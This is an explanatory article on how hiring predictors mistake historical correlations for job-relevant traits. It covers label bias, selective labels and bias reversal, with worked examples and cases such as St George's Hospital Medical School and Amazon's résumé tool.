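# Correlation and Causation in Hiring Algorithms: How a Predictor Mistakes a Historical Pattern for a Job-Relevant Trait

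## What a hiring predictor estimates

Hiring algorithms are programs that screen, score or rank job applicants. Many contain a predictor, a statistical model that turns facts about an applicant into a score. An employer or its vendor fits the predictor to records of past applicants or employees, then uses it on new applicants. Those who resemble people who succeeded before get high scores. The resemblance may be in a job-relevant trait, one that affects how well a person does the work, or in something that was merely correlated with success in the old records. The usual fitting procedures don't separate these cases because they don't distinguish causation from correlation.

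Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Odd patterns can turn up in these tools. Rieke and Bogen (2018), in *Help Wanted*, describe a résumé-screening company that examined its own model and found that being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school were two strong signals of success. They add that neither had any causal link to job performance.

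### Fitting a predictor

A hiring predictor is trained on a table with one row for each past applicant. Most columns hold features, which are recorded facts that the predictor may use, such as a word in a résumé or a test result. One column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome that the predictor has to reproduce, such as whether the applicant was hired or how a supervisor rated them.

When a dataset has one feature and many rows, fitting a predictor only requires counting. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, begins with the example of guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The method is to count the males and females at each number of rings and guess whichever sex is more common there. The resulting rule guesses "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine. It is often wrong, because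 rings carry little information about sex, but no other rule based on rings alone makes fewer mistakes. The same counting gives a crude hiring predictor when the two outcomes are hired and rejected instead of male and female.

A score keeps the proportions instead of turning them into a verdict. Write X for the features and Y for the label, with Y = 1 for "hired" and Y = 0 for "not hired". The ideal score for an applicant with features x is then

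r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

which is the probability of the label given the features: among people with exactly these features, the share whose label is 1. The textbook chapter *Classification* calls this function a "statistical lookup table". It is ideal in a precise sense, since of all possible scores it has the smallest average squared error, the average of (Y − score)².

No employer can fill in the whole lookup table. Thirty yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion combinations, and nearly all of those will have no past applicant in them. The modeller therefore assumes a simpler form for the score, often a weighted sum:

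score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each weight w is the number of points that its feature adds or takes away. The method of least squares finds the weights that minimize the total squared error over the past applicants. One way to find them is to start from arbitrary weights, compare the scores with the labels, shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat until the error stops falling. Neural networks use a far more flexible formula than a weighted sum, and many tools measure error differently, but the aim is still to produce scores close to the labels.

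A feature gets a weight only because it helps bring the scores closer to the labels. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Kim (2017) makes the broader point that data mining techniques search for any statistical relationship in the data, whether or not anyone understands the reason for it.

The employer turns scores into recommendations by picking a cut-off. If a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are equally bad, the best cut-off is one half, which makes the fewest mistakes. An employer who considers a bad hire worse than a missed good one should set it higher. Wherever the cut-off is set, the score describes a group of people. If 70% of everyone who scores 0.7 turns out to have the label, the score is calibrated at that value, but any particular applicant in that group does not necessarily have a 70% chance. Some may be almost certain to have the label and others very unlikely to, even if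 the recorded features can't distinguish them.

### The label and the target

An employer usually wants to know how well an applicant would do the job, rather than whether past managers would have hired them. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) represents this target as an unobservable quantity, Y*. The data contain only recorded outcomes, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, each of which is at best a reasonable substitute for Y*.

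Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that a "good" employee is not a self-evident category. Before a model can be fitted, someone must translate the word into a specific, measurable property, and reasonable people will disagree about which one. Rieke and Bogen list the measures employers commonly use: performance evaluations, the quantity or quality of a worker's output, promotions and disciplinary records, and length of stay. Each could be misleading. For example, an employee may stay ten years because they have no other offers, rather than because they are good at the work.

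Guerdan, Wu and Coston (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that an interviewer can at least think about future job performance, whereas a model is trained to predict whatever label the existing data set contains. They call it a "proxy label". The term can be confusing, because in debates about discrimination a proxy is usually a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic such as sex or race.

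Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the gap between label and target. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that wants to predict "employee quality" but actually predicts performance-review scores from résumés. It uses these predictions to score applicants, then checks the model for fairness on held-out records. If the reviews are biased, the model can still pass, because the check uses the same reviews as its standard of truth. Accuracy figures have the same weakness: according to *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), when the test records were labeled by the same process as the training records, the figures measure how well the model predicts the label and leave the true outcome untested. Collecting more records doesn't fix this, since it only brings the score closer to the probability of the label.

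A product from the vendor pymetrics, whose data Bommasani and colleagues analysed, shows how much a label can differ from the target. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and the software turns their play into features. For each client, pymetrics fits a separate model, using at least 50 people who currently do the job at that firm as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the vendor's standard practice is to recommend applicants who score above 0.5. Between December 2018 and December 2022, these models scored about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers and, on average, rated 41.8% of them "do not recommend".

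Such a score estimates whether a pattern of play came from the firm's chosen employees or from the random profiles, and it need not involve anyone's job performance. If an employer nominates only its best workers, the label moves closer to the target, and Bommasani and colleagues describe the choice of employees as a client's main influence on its model. The score also depends on how many random profiles the vendor compares with the employees, unless the vendor corrects for that number, so a score of 0.5 can't be read as an even chance of doing well. The games may still pick out good workers, but Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether they do.

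### Cause and correlation

Two things are correlated when knowing one helps to predict the other. One causes the other when changing the first, and leaving everything else alone, would change the second. Prediction needs only correlation. Hardt and Recht trace this idea to the astronomer Edmond Halley, who they say discovered that "prediction requires no physics". In 1693 he used records of births and deaths in Breslau to work out what a life annuity should cost at each age, without needing a theory of why people die.

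Researchers keep track of causes by drawing diagrams in which an arrow from A to B means that A affects B. Leaving out the arrow assumes that A has no direct effect on B, and *Causal evidence in health decision making* treats this assumption as more important than the claim made by drawing one. Correlations in hiring data depend a good deal on three small patterns of arrows.

| Pattern | Example |
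|---|---|
| Confounder (a common cause) | unpaid internship ← family wealth → elite degree |
| Mediator (a step on the way) | training course → skill → job performance |
| Collider (a common effect) | test result → hired ← personal referral |

Family wealth is a confounder if it makes both the internship and the degree more likely. The two will then be correlated even if neither causes the other. The correlation disappears among people of equal wealth if wealth was its only source.

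In the second row, skill is a mediator, meaning that the course improves performance by improving skill. Here too the correlation disappears among people with the same level of skill, because two equally skilled workers will perform equally well whether or not they took the course. This does not mean the course was useless, since it improved the skill of those who took it.

*Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* describes a path through a confounder or a mediator as open, meaning that it carries a statistical association, and a path through a collider as closed. The collider path opens when someone looks only at cases that share the common effect. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 25 have both a good test result and a referral, 25 have only the good result, 25 have only the referral and 25 have neither, so the two are unrelated. The firm hires the 75 who have at least one.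 All 25 hires without a referral have a good test result, compared with only 25 of the 50 hires with one. A researcher who saw only the staff would conclude that referred people do worse on tests, but the firm's own hiring rule produced that relationship, which did not exist among the applicants.

*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that different causal structures can produce identical statistical associations. Choosing between causal diagrams therefore requires knowledge of how the data arose. This affects what an employer may claim about a predictor. US law allows an employer to defend a test that disadvantages a protected group by showing that the test is "job related". Kim argues that if this means only "statistically correlated", the defence is a tautology for a data-driven model, which by definition relies on variables that correlate in some sense with the job. She thinks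 it is better to ask what the correlation means.

### A population of 1,000 applicants

An invented population can show the difficulty exactly because its causes are known. In this one, 500 men and 500 women apply for the same kind of job. Half of each group is skilled, and job performance depends on skill alone. Forty percent of the men and ten percent of the women play lacrosse. Within each sex, skilled and unskilled people are equally likely to play.

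Past managers favoured skill and also favoured men. They hired each applicant with a probability of

0.2 + 0.4 (if skilled) − 0.2 (if a woman)

and the counts below follow these probabilities to the letter, which keeps luck out of the example.

| Group | Applicants | Lacrosse players | Probability of hire | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled men | 250 | 100 | 0.6 | 150 |
| Unskilled men | 250 | 100 | 0.2 | 50 |
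| Skilled women | 250 | 25 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Unskilled women | 250 | 25 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 250 | 0.3 | 300 |

The managers thus hired 40% of the men and 20% of the women. They paid no attention to lacrosse.

Now let a vendor fit a predictor to these records, with "hired" as the label and lacrosse as the only feature. Of the 250 lacrosse players, the managers hired 90, or 36%. Of the 750 other applicants they hired 210, or 28%. Least squares reproduces those two proportions exactly:

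score = 0.28 + 0.08 (if the applicant plays lacrosse)

Predicting the overall rate of 0.30 for every applicant gives a total squared error of 210. Taking lacrosse into account lowers it slightly, to 208.8, so the fitting procedure uses the feature, as it would any other that reduced the error.

An employer who ranked applicants by this score would place all 250 lacrosse players at the top, including 25 unskilled women whom the old managers would never have hired. The 375 skilled applicants who don't play would rank below them. Yet exactly half of the players are skilled, the same share as among the other applicants. The managers hired 36% of the players and 28% of the others, even though playing lacrosse affected neither anyone's performance nor any manager's decision.

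## How past decisions enter the label

Lacrosse players scored higher in the running example because most of them were men and the old managers favoured men. The managers' preference was in the label, and lacrosse was merely the one feature that could pick it up. If the vendor supplies skill and sex as features instead, least squares returns the managers' own rule:

score = 0.2 + 0.4 (if skilled) − 0.2 (if a woman)

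This score fits the label as well as any score could, but sex has no effect on performance in this population. The penalty of 0.2 measures the managers' behaviour, and it lowers the score of a new woman applicant.

More records would only make the estimate of the penalty more precise. If real decisions vary randomly around these probabilities, the estimate would fall between about 0.15 and 0.25 in 95% of samples of 1,000 applicants, and between 0.195 and 0.205 in 95% of samples of 100,000.

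A predictor can even treat women worse than the managers did. With a cut-off of 0.5, it recommends only the 250 skilled men, who score 0.6. It recommends no women, because even skilled women score 0.4, although the managers hired 100 women. These recommendations match 750 of the 1,000 past decisions. A rule that recommended every skilled applicant would predict job performance perfectly but match only 700 of those decisions, so an employer who chose the rule that best matched past decisions would choose the wrong one.

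### Random and systematic error

Some errors in labels do much less harm. Suppose the label is meant to record skill, but a clerk enters 20% of the labels wrongly, regardless of the applicant's skill or sex. Then 80% of skilled people and 20% of unskilled people are labeled "skilled", so the fitted score is 0.8 for skilled people and 0.2 for unskilled people. The errors shrink the gap between the two groups from 1 to 0.6, but skilled people still rank first and sex still has no effect on the score.

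Suppose the clerk makes mistakes only about skilled women, recording 20% of them as unskilled. The predictor then gives skilled men a score of 1 and skilled women a score of 0.8. It learns the error as if it were a fact about women, because nothing in the table distinguishes a wrong label from a right one.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, give a mathematical model of such one-sided errors, which they call labeling bias. One of their examples is a résumé scorer trained on the past scores of a biased hiring manager. The population has an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B. Features don't settle everything, so even the best possible rule is wrong about any given person with probability η. The bias then turns each positive label in group B into a negative one with probability ν, and leaves group A alone. Among the members of B whom the best rule would accept,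 the share who still have a positive label is

(1 − η)(1 − ν)

Once this share drops below one half, a learner that minimizes mistakes rejects everyone in group B. If η is 0.2, this happens when ν exceeds 0.375. So if selectors overlook four in ten of the good candidates in a group, the resulting predictor can reject all of them. Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, so a shortage of records does not cause this.

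They also prove that a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the learner to accept the same share of positively labeled people in both groups, can correct for the biased labels. The best rule still meets this requirement on the biased data because the flipped labels are spread evenly over the good members of B. Under the constraint, a learner that rejects all of B must also reject all of A, which causes too many mistakes if A is large. When B makes up no more than a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the constrained learner finds the best rule for any ν below 1.

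The proof assumes that good candidates are equally common in both groups, which Blum and Stangl acknowledge may not be realistic everywhere. It also assumes that the bias does not depend on applicants' features, which is false in the running example. The managers hired 200 men, of whom 150 were skilled, and 100 women, all of them skilled. A rule that recommends every skilled applicant would accept 75% of the hired men and 100% of the hired women. The constraint requires these rates to be equal, so it would exclude this rule even though the rule is correct. An employer would need the true labels to find out which kind of bias its records contain, and if it had those labels it would not need the correction.

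### A program built to agree with its selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a predictor of this kind in the 1980s. Its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, had studied how he and his colleagues sifted applications and written a program to imitate them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in the *British Medical Journal* editorial *A Blot on the Profession*, report that he modified it until, by 1979, it had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. Franglen worked out the rules himself, whereas a modern vendor would let software set the weights, but both aim to match the same sort of label, the judgement of past selectors.

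The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could add 15 points, and being a woman added three on average. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, came across an administrator using the program and asked him to enter the same applicant twice, first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. In *A racist episode* (2020), Collier recalls that the score rose from 19 to 37, enough to turn an interview into a rejection. The difference of 18 points is the sum of the two penalties. Because Collier changed nothing else, it was also the causal effect of sex and ethnicity on the score, which would have been hard to measure as cleanly with a human panel.

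Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). Lowry and Macpherson estimated that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race.

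Administrators had concluded that the program could replace human selectors because its decisions closely matched the panel's. The match was not evidence of fairness, because the panel had the same bias, and removing the penalties would probably have made the match worse. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias. They also point out that 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London school, which they find more worrying than reassuring. But nobody could tell from such figures how the other schools' selectors behaved without knowing who had applied to each school.

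### How much bias hiring decisions contain

More recent evidence comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications and vary the details at random. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent four pairs of applications to each job. Each pair had one application with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. Because they assigned the names at random, the names had no systematic connection with qualifications, so a gap in employers' responses shows an effect of the name.

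Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, which is 9% of the contact rate for Black names. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly flag at most about one of them.

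Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but the gap between them varied even more across companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured men, and others, such as clothing shops, favoured women. If a vendor pooled the records of all 108 companies, its model might therefore learn almost no effect of sex, while models fitted to each company separately could learn opposite effects.

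These gaps are far smaller than the 20 points in the running example, and they concern first contact, well before a job offer. A two-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance in a few hundred records but clear in a hundred thousand, so the employers with the most data are also the most likely to pass on a mild bias.

### Resemblance to current staff

Some predictors, including the pymetrics models, were trained to recognize people who resemble the firm's current employees. This label reflects everything that determined who works there, including who applied. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply to a firm whose managers have no bias and hire 40% of each group. A predictor trained on "hired" learns no penalty for women, because the two rates are equal. The firm now employs 360 men and 40 women. Suppose a vendor then trains a second predictor to distinguish these 400 employees from 400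 random profiles, half of them women. In its data, 360 of the 560 men (64%) are employees, compared with 40 of the 240 women (17%). The second predictor gives women a penalty of 0.48, although nobody made a biased decision.

The difference between these labels is relevant to the best-known failure of a hiring algorithm, which Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*. Starting in 2014, a team at Amazon built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men.

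By 2015 Amazon had realized that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but people familiar with the work told Dastin that this did not guarantee the programs would not find other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. That risk would remain if the label stayed the same, because any other word that correlated with being a man would still have helped to predict it.

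Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, after executives lost hope for the project. Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources described the results as almost random. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute the sources' claim that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations.

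Dastin relied on five anonymous sources, and the story includes no scores or data. It doesn't specify how large the penalties were, how many of the 500 models had them, whether they kept any woman from being hired, or what label the models were trained on. Dastin attributes the bias to the predominance of men among the résumés. The statistician Thomas Lumley (2018) objected that a model should estimate the probability of acceptance, which human bias would affect but the overall proportion of men would not. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, interpreted the tool as searching for résumés like those it was trained on. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that such a tool is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the demographics of the existing workforce.

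Lumley's objection holds if the label was "hired", and Goodman's explanation fits if the label was resemblance to the staff. Dastin's story says the models gave little weight to skills common across IT applicants, such as writing code, which is weak evidence that the label was "hired". Those skills would easily distinguish Amazon's programmers from random members of the public, but they would help little in distinguishing the programmers it hired from those it turned down.

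### Supervisors' ratings

An employer that distrusts its past hiring decisions can use performance ratings as the label instead, although it has these only for the people it hired. Ratings are closer to job performance than hiring decisions are, but they also reflect the rules that supervisors have to follow. Fortune (2022) describes an earlier report, based on an Amazon employee's account, that the company required a certain percentage of staff in each tier, so managers sometimes had to give adequate workers low ratings. Amazon denied ranking its staff this way, and its 2022 manual contained no such quotas. Where a firm uses quotas, a decent worker in a strong team can get the same label as a poor worker in a weak one.

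Supervisors' expectations can also affect ratings, especially when the rating is a forecast. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. Each year supervisors rated employees' past performance and future potential, both from 1 to 3. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top rating for performance, but 28% less likely to get it for potential.

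The supervisors might have known something about the women's prospects that past performance did not show. To test this, Benson and colleagues took men and women who had received the same performance and potential ratings and compared their performance ratings a year later. The women scored higher by about 0.03 points on the three-point scale (Benson, Li and Shue, *Supplemental Appendix*, 2025). That advantage is small, but it is about a third of the gap in later performance between employees rated medium and low for potential. Even so, supervisors again gave women lower potential ratings the following year.

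This test uses one supervisor's rating to check another, so it would fail if supervisors overrated women's performance. Benson and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because employees never saw their ratings and so could not have been encouraged by them. Among 1,062 workers with sales figures who had received both kinds of rating at some point, women sold more relative to their targets than men did and had higher performance ratings, but they had lower ratings for potential. People who left the firm had no later rating, but the men who left were disproportionately weak performers, so their absence should have made the remaining men look better.

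A predictor trained on these potential ratings would learn to score women lower. It would also learn something useful, because among people with equal performance ratings, those with higher potential ratings performed better the next year. Benson and colleagues calculate that if the firm ignored both potential ratings and sex when promoting people, the promotion gap would nearly vanish, but the people it promoted would perform worse on average. An employer that drops the ratings to remove the bias therefore also loses useful information.

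### Promotion and length of stay

Promotion is often the result of a rating, so it is a less solid fact than it looks. At the retail chain, 12.6% of men and 11.0% of women were promoted each year, and differences in potential ratings accounted for about half of the gap. Promotion also depends on who gets the opportunity to show their ability. *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work* (Bircan, Friebel and Stahl) analysed more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution and found that the choice of project leaders was crucial in explaining why women there received fewer promotions early in their careers.

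Employees' own circumstances can also affect promotions. Benson and colleagues could not tell who had turned down a promotion, but they could separate out promotions that required a move to another state. Women were 62% less likely than men to get one of these, and potential ratings explained only 12% of that gap. Women were 10% less likely to get a promotion within the same state, and the ratings explained 77% of that gap. These in-state promotions made up 90% of the total. A predictor trained on "promoted" would therefore pick up some mixture of performance, supervisors' expectations and willingness to move.

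Length of stay can be measured without anyone's judgment, and it carries some information about performance. Men with the lowest performance rating left the chain at an annualized rate of 63.9%, compared with 42.1% for the whole sample. But people also leave because of how the firm treats them. When a colleague under the same manager was promoted and they were not, men became 32% more likely to leave than usual, and women with the same ratings became 12% more likely. Among those with the top performance rating, the increases were 40% for men and at most 1.5% for women.

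Managers seem to have anticipated this. Employees the firm considered likely to leave went on to get higher potential ratings, more promotions and more pay than others with the same ratings, although their later performance was no better. How long someone stayed therefore depended partly on what the firm did to keep them. At this chain, a predictor trained on length of stay would partly select for people who put up with a missed promotion.

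## When only hired people's performance is known

Even if an employer predicts performance instead of managers' decisions, and measures it without error or bias, it has performance labels only for the people it hired. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem. One of its examples is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge releases them.

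A predictor trained on such records estimates a different quantity, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Instead of the probability of good performance given the features, it estimates

P(Y = 1 | X = x, hired)

which is the share of good performers among people who have these features and whom the managers also chose.

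In the running example, this changes the sign of the weight on lacrosse. Performance depends on skill alone, so let the label be 1 for skilled people, and let the predictor see lacrosse but not skill. Of the people hired, 75% of the men and all of the women are skilled, because women faced a higher bar. Men make up 80 of the 90 lacrosse players among the hires, but only 120 of the 210 others. As a result, 70 of the 90 players are skilled (78%), compared with 180 of the 210 others (86%), and least squares gives

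score = 0.86 − 0.08 (if the applicant plays lacrosse)

With "hired" as the label, lacrosse added 0.08. Among all 1,000 applicants, it has no relation to skill, either overall or within each sex. The new penalty arises because being hired is a collider, meaning that both skill and sex affect it. Among hires alone, women appear more skilled than men, and playing lacrosse is a sign of being a man. A test on other hires would show the same pattern, because the same managers chose them.

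The missing labels also make it hard to judge a new hiring rule. Suppose the employer wants to know how many skilled people it would get by hiring all 250 lacrosse players. It has labels only for the 90 the managers hired, of whom 70 are skilled. The other 160 could all be skilled or all unskilled, so the skilled share could be anything from 28% to 92%. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem when he worked on small loans. Repayment records could be used to check the predictor when it rejected applicants the loan officers had approved, but not when it approved applicants they had rejected, because those loans were never made.

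### Inheriting a bias or reversing it

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that under selective labels, a predictor trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias, although people often assume the predictor will repeat it. Rambachan and Roth develop their model for police searches and then apply it to hiring.

In the hiring version, a manager sees an applicant's recorded features X and group R, where R = 1 for the disadvantaged group. The manager also sees something the records leave out, U, such as how the applicant came across in person. The manager uses all of this to estimate the applicant's productivity Y, and hires anyone for whom

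E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR

Here c is the ordinary bar and τ is how much more the manager demands from the disadvantaged group. Economists call this taste-based discrimination because the manager acts as if hiring from the group cost extra.

Consider applicants from one group with identical recorded features. Their average productivity is μ, and the manager's private information moves each estimate above or below μ by some amount U*. A predictor trained on the performance of those hired will give all of them the score

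μ + E[U* | U* ≥ c + τR − μ]

The second term is the average of U* among those who cleared the bar. Raising the bar can't lower the average of the people above it. For example, if the manager's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, people above a bar of 0.5 average 0.75, and people above a bar of 0.7 average 0.85. So the more prejudiced the manager, the higher the predictor scores the disadvantaged group, while scores for the other group stay the same. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

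The result depends on the label. If the predictor is trained on all applicants with "hired" as the label, more prejudice lowers the disadvantaged group's scores. The same happens if the label is "hired and performed well", which counts everyone the managers rejected as a failure. The running example shows all three cases when sex is the only feature:

| Label | Records used | Score for men | Score for women |
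|---|---|---|---|
| Performed well | people hired | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Hired | all applicants | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Hired and performed well | all applicants | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Skilled (the truth) | all applicants | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A predictor whose bias has reversed is still inaccurate. An employer who ranked applicants by the scores in the top row would put 250 unskilled women ahead of 250 skilled men. Rambachan and Roth note that as prejudice grows, the disadvantaged group's scores move further from the truth, even though the error favours the group. The same mechanism can harm a group that managers once favoured. If a firm lowered its hiring standard for some group as affirmative action, the people it hired from that group would perform worse on average, and a predictor trained on their performance would give later applicants from the group lower scores.

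This result depends on the managers' private information. If the vendor could record skill, the predictor would give every skilled person a 1 and every unskilled person a 0, and sex wouldn't improve its predictions. Random errors in the managers' judgement don't remove the reversal, as long as they meet a technical condition that bell-shaped errors satisfy. Biased ratings, such as the ratings of potential that Benson and colleagues studied, could remove the reversal, because Rambachan and Roth assume that hired people's labels are accurate.

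Leaving group membership out of the features makes the outcome harder to predict. If the other features fully identify a person's group, leaving it out changes nothing. If they identify it only partly, the gap between the groups can grow or shrink, because a stricter hiring standard for one group also changes the scores of people in the other group who have the same features. In the running example, lacrosse is a weak predictor of sex, so the gap between women's and men's average scores shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.02.

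Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on real features, using records of more than 350,000 New York police searches from 2008 to 2013. They treated half of the searches as if they had not happened, chose which ones using rules that were increasingly harsh towards Black people, and trained predictors on the resulting data. As the rules became harsher, the predictor trained on whether contraband was found among those searched placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while predictors trained on the other two labels placed more there. This supports the mechanism, but because the researchers set the bias themselves, it does not show how often real decision-makers discriminate in the way the model assumes. They note that other forms of discrimination, such as stereotypes and noisier assessments of one group, might lead to different conclusions.

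Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compares how profitable two predictors are for an employer assessing applicants from a disadvantaged group. One predicts performance among hires, and the other predicts being hired. Jin proves that the performance predictor is more profitable when past prejudice is below a single threshold, and the hiring predictor is more profitable above it. Under severe prejudice, the few people hired from the group are so exceptional that scores based on their performance greatly overrate the group's other applicants.

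### Learning from inconsistent decisions

Some employers use labels that count rejected applicants as failures. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a large company that trained a résumé screener for software engineers on several hundred thousand past applications. The label was whether the applicant got a job offer, so applicants whom the human screeners never interviewed counted as failures. Rambachan and Roth's reasoning implies that such a predictor should inherit the screeners' bias, but Cowgill argues that it can be less biased than the screeners if their decisions were inconsistent enough.

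In his model, a recruiter can give one interview and must choose between two types of candidate. The better type passes the interview with probability p₁ and the weaker type with probability p₀. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker type, but chance influences such as mood sometimes change the decision, so the better type gets the interview with probability q, which is at most one half. The predictor learns a score of q × p₁ for the better type and (1 − q) × p₀ for the weaker type, and it always recommends the type with the higher score.

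Suppose p₁ is 0.6 and p₀ is 0.2. The outcome depends on how often the recruiter departs from the bias:

| How often the recruiter picks the better type | Score, better type | Score, weaker type | Recruiter's pass rate | Predictor's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.20 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the time | 0.12 | 0.16 | 28% | 20% |
| 30% of the time | 0.18 | 0.14 | 32% | 60% |

If the recruiter is perfectly consistent, the predictor gets no evidence about the better type and copies the bias. If the recruiter is slightly inconsistent, the predictor does worse than the recruiter, because it removes the recruiter's occasional choices of the better type. Once q exceeds 25%, the evidence outweighs the bias and the predictor always picks the better type. If the weaker type passed half the time instead of a fifth, q would have to exceed 45%, so the bias is easier to correct when the weaker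 type performs much worse.

A predictor fits the old records best when the old decisions were consistent, but it then has the least chance of correcting them. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, adds that experts' decisions may be poor training data if the experts are too consistent.

Rambachan and Roth assume that the managers' unrecorded information is related to productivity, whereas in Cowgill's model it is pure noise, which works like a small accidental experiment. Cowgill's argument also requires interviewers to be reasonably fair. If they undervalue the better type's performance severely enough, no amount of inconsistency in choosing whom to interview will fix the predictor.

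To test the company's predictor, Cowgill had it score about 40,000 new applicants. It gave around 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these 800 got an interview automatically, and the rest went through the human screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

The screeners interviewed about half of the applicants left to them. Automatic approval raised the interview rate by 30 percentage points, and most of those still not interviewed had withdrawn. The extra interviews therefore went to people the screeners would have rejected, and supplied some of the labels that are normally missing. These people had a pass rate of 37%, calculated by dividing the extra passes by the extra interviews. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass than applicants chosen by both the predictor and the screeners, and 18% more likely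 to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted.

The predictor also chose more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of non-elite colleges and people without referrals or experience. Its weights alone would not have shown this, because a predictor can subtract points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if human screeners penalized inexperience even more.

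This is good evidence that a predictor trained on flawed decisions can choose better than the people who made them, at least for one job at one company. It is weaker evidence for Cowgill's explanation that the gains came from applicants whom screeners had judged inconsistently. In his 2020 draft, the section on the role of noise is only a heading, and several comparisons are still placeholders. The company also gave no random interviews to applicants scoring below 10%, so the experiment can't show how many good applicants both the predictor and the screeners missed.

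### Reweighting the people who were hired

Statisticians often deal with an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it. In inverse probability weighting, each hired person counts

1 / P(hired | features)

times. If managers hired a quarter of the applicants of some kind, each of those hires counts four times and so also represents three people who were turned away. The method works if two conditions hold. Among people with the same recorded features, hiring must be unrelated to performance. Everyone must also have had some chance of being hired, which statisticians call positivity.

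Both conditions fail in the running example. Suppose the vendor's predictor still sees only lacrosse, but the vendor can use other information to calculate the weights:

| Weights based on | Players skilled | Others skilled |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 78% | 86% |
| Sex | 80% | 90% |
| Sex and skill | 56% | 71% |
| All applicants (the truth) | 50% | 50% |

Weighting by sex counts each hired man 2.5 times and each hired woman five times. This restores the right number of women but treats them all as skilled, so the false penalty for lacrosse grows from 8 points to 10. Weighting by sex and skill uses the managers' actual hiring probabilities and brings the overall skill levels closer to the truth, but the penalty grows to 16 points. The managers hired no unskilled women, so nobody in the weighted data represents the 250 who applied, most of whom don't play lacrosse.

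De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because human decision-makers find some cases so easy that they always decide them the same way. For these cases a predictor can only extrapolate from other people, though its guess may be right. If the vendor gave the predictor skill and sex as features, a weighted sum fitted to the other three groups would correctly give unskilled women a score of 0. But this works only because skill has the same effect on men's and women's performance, which no one can confirm from the records of hires.

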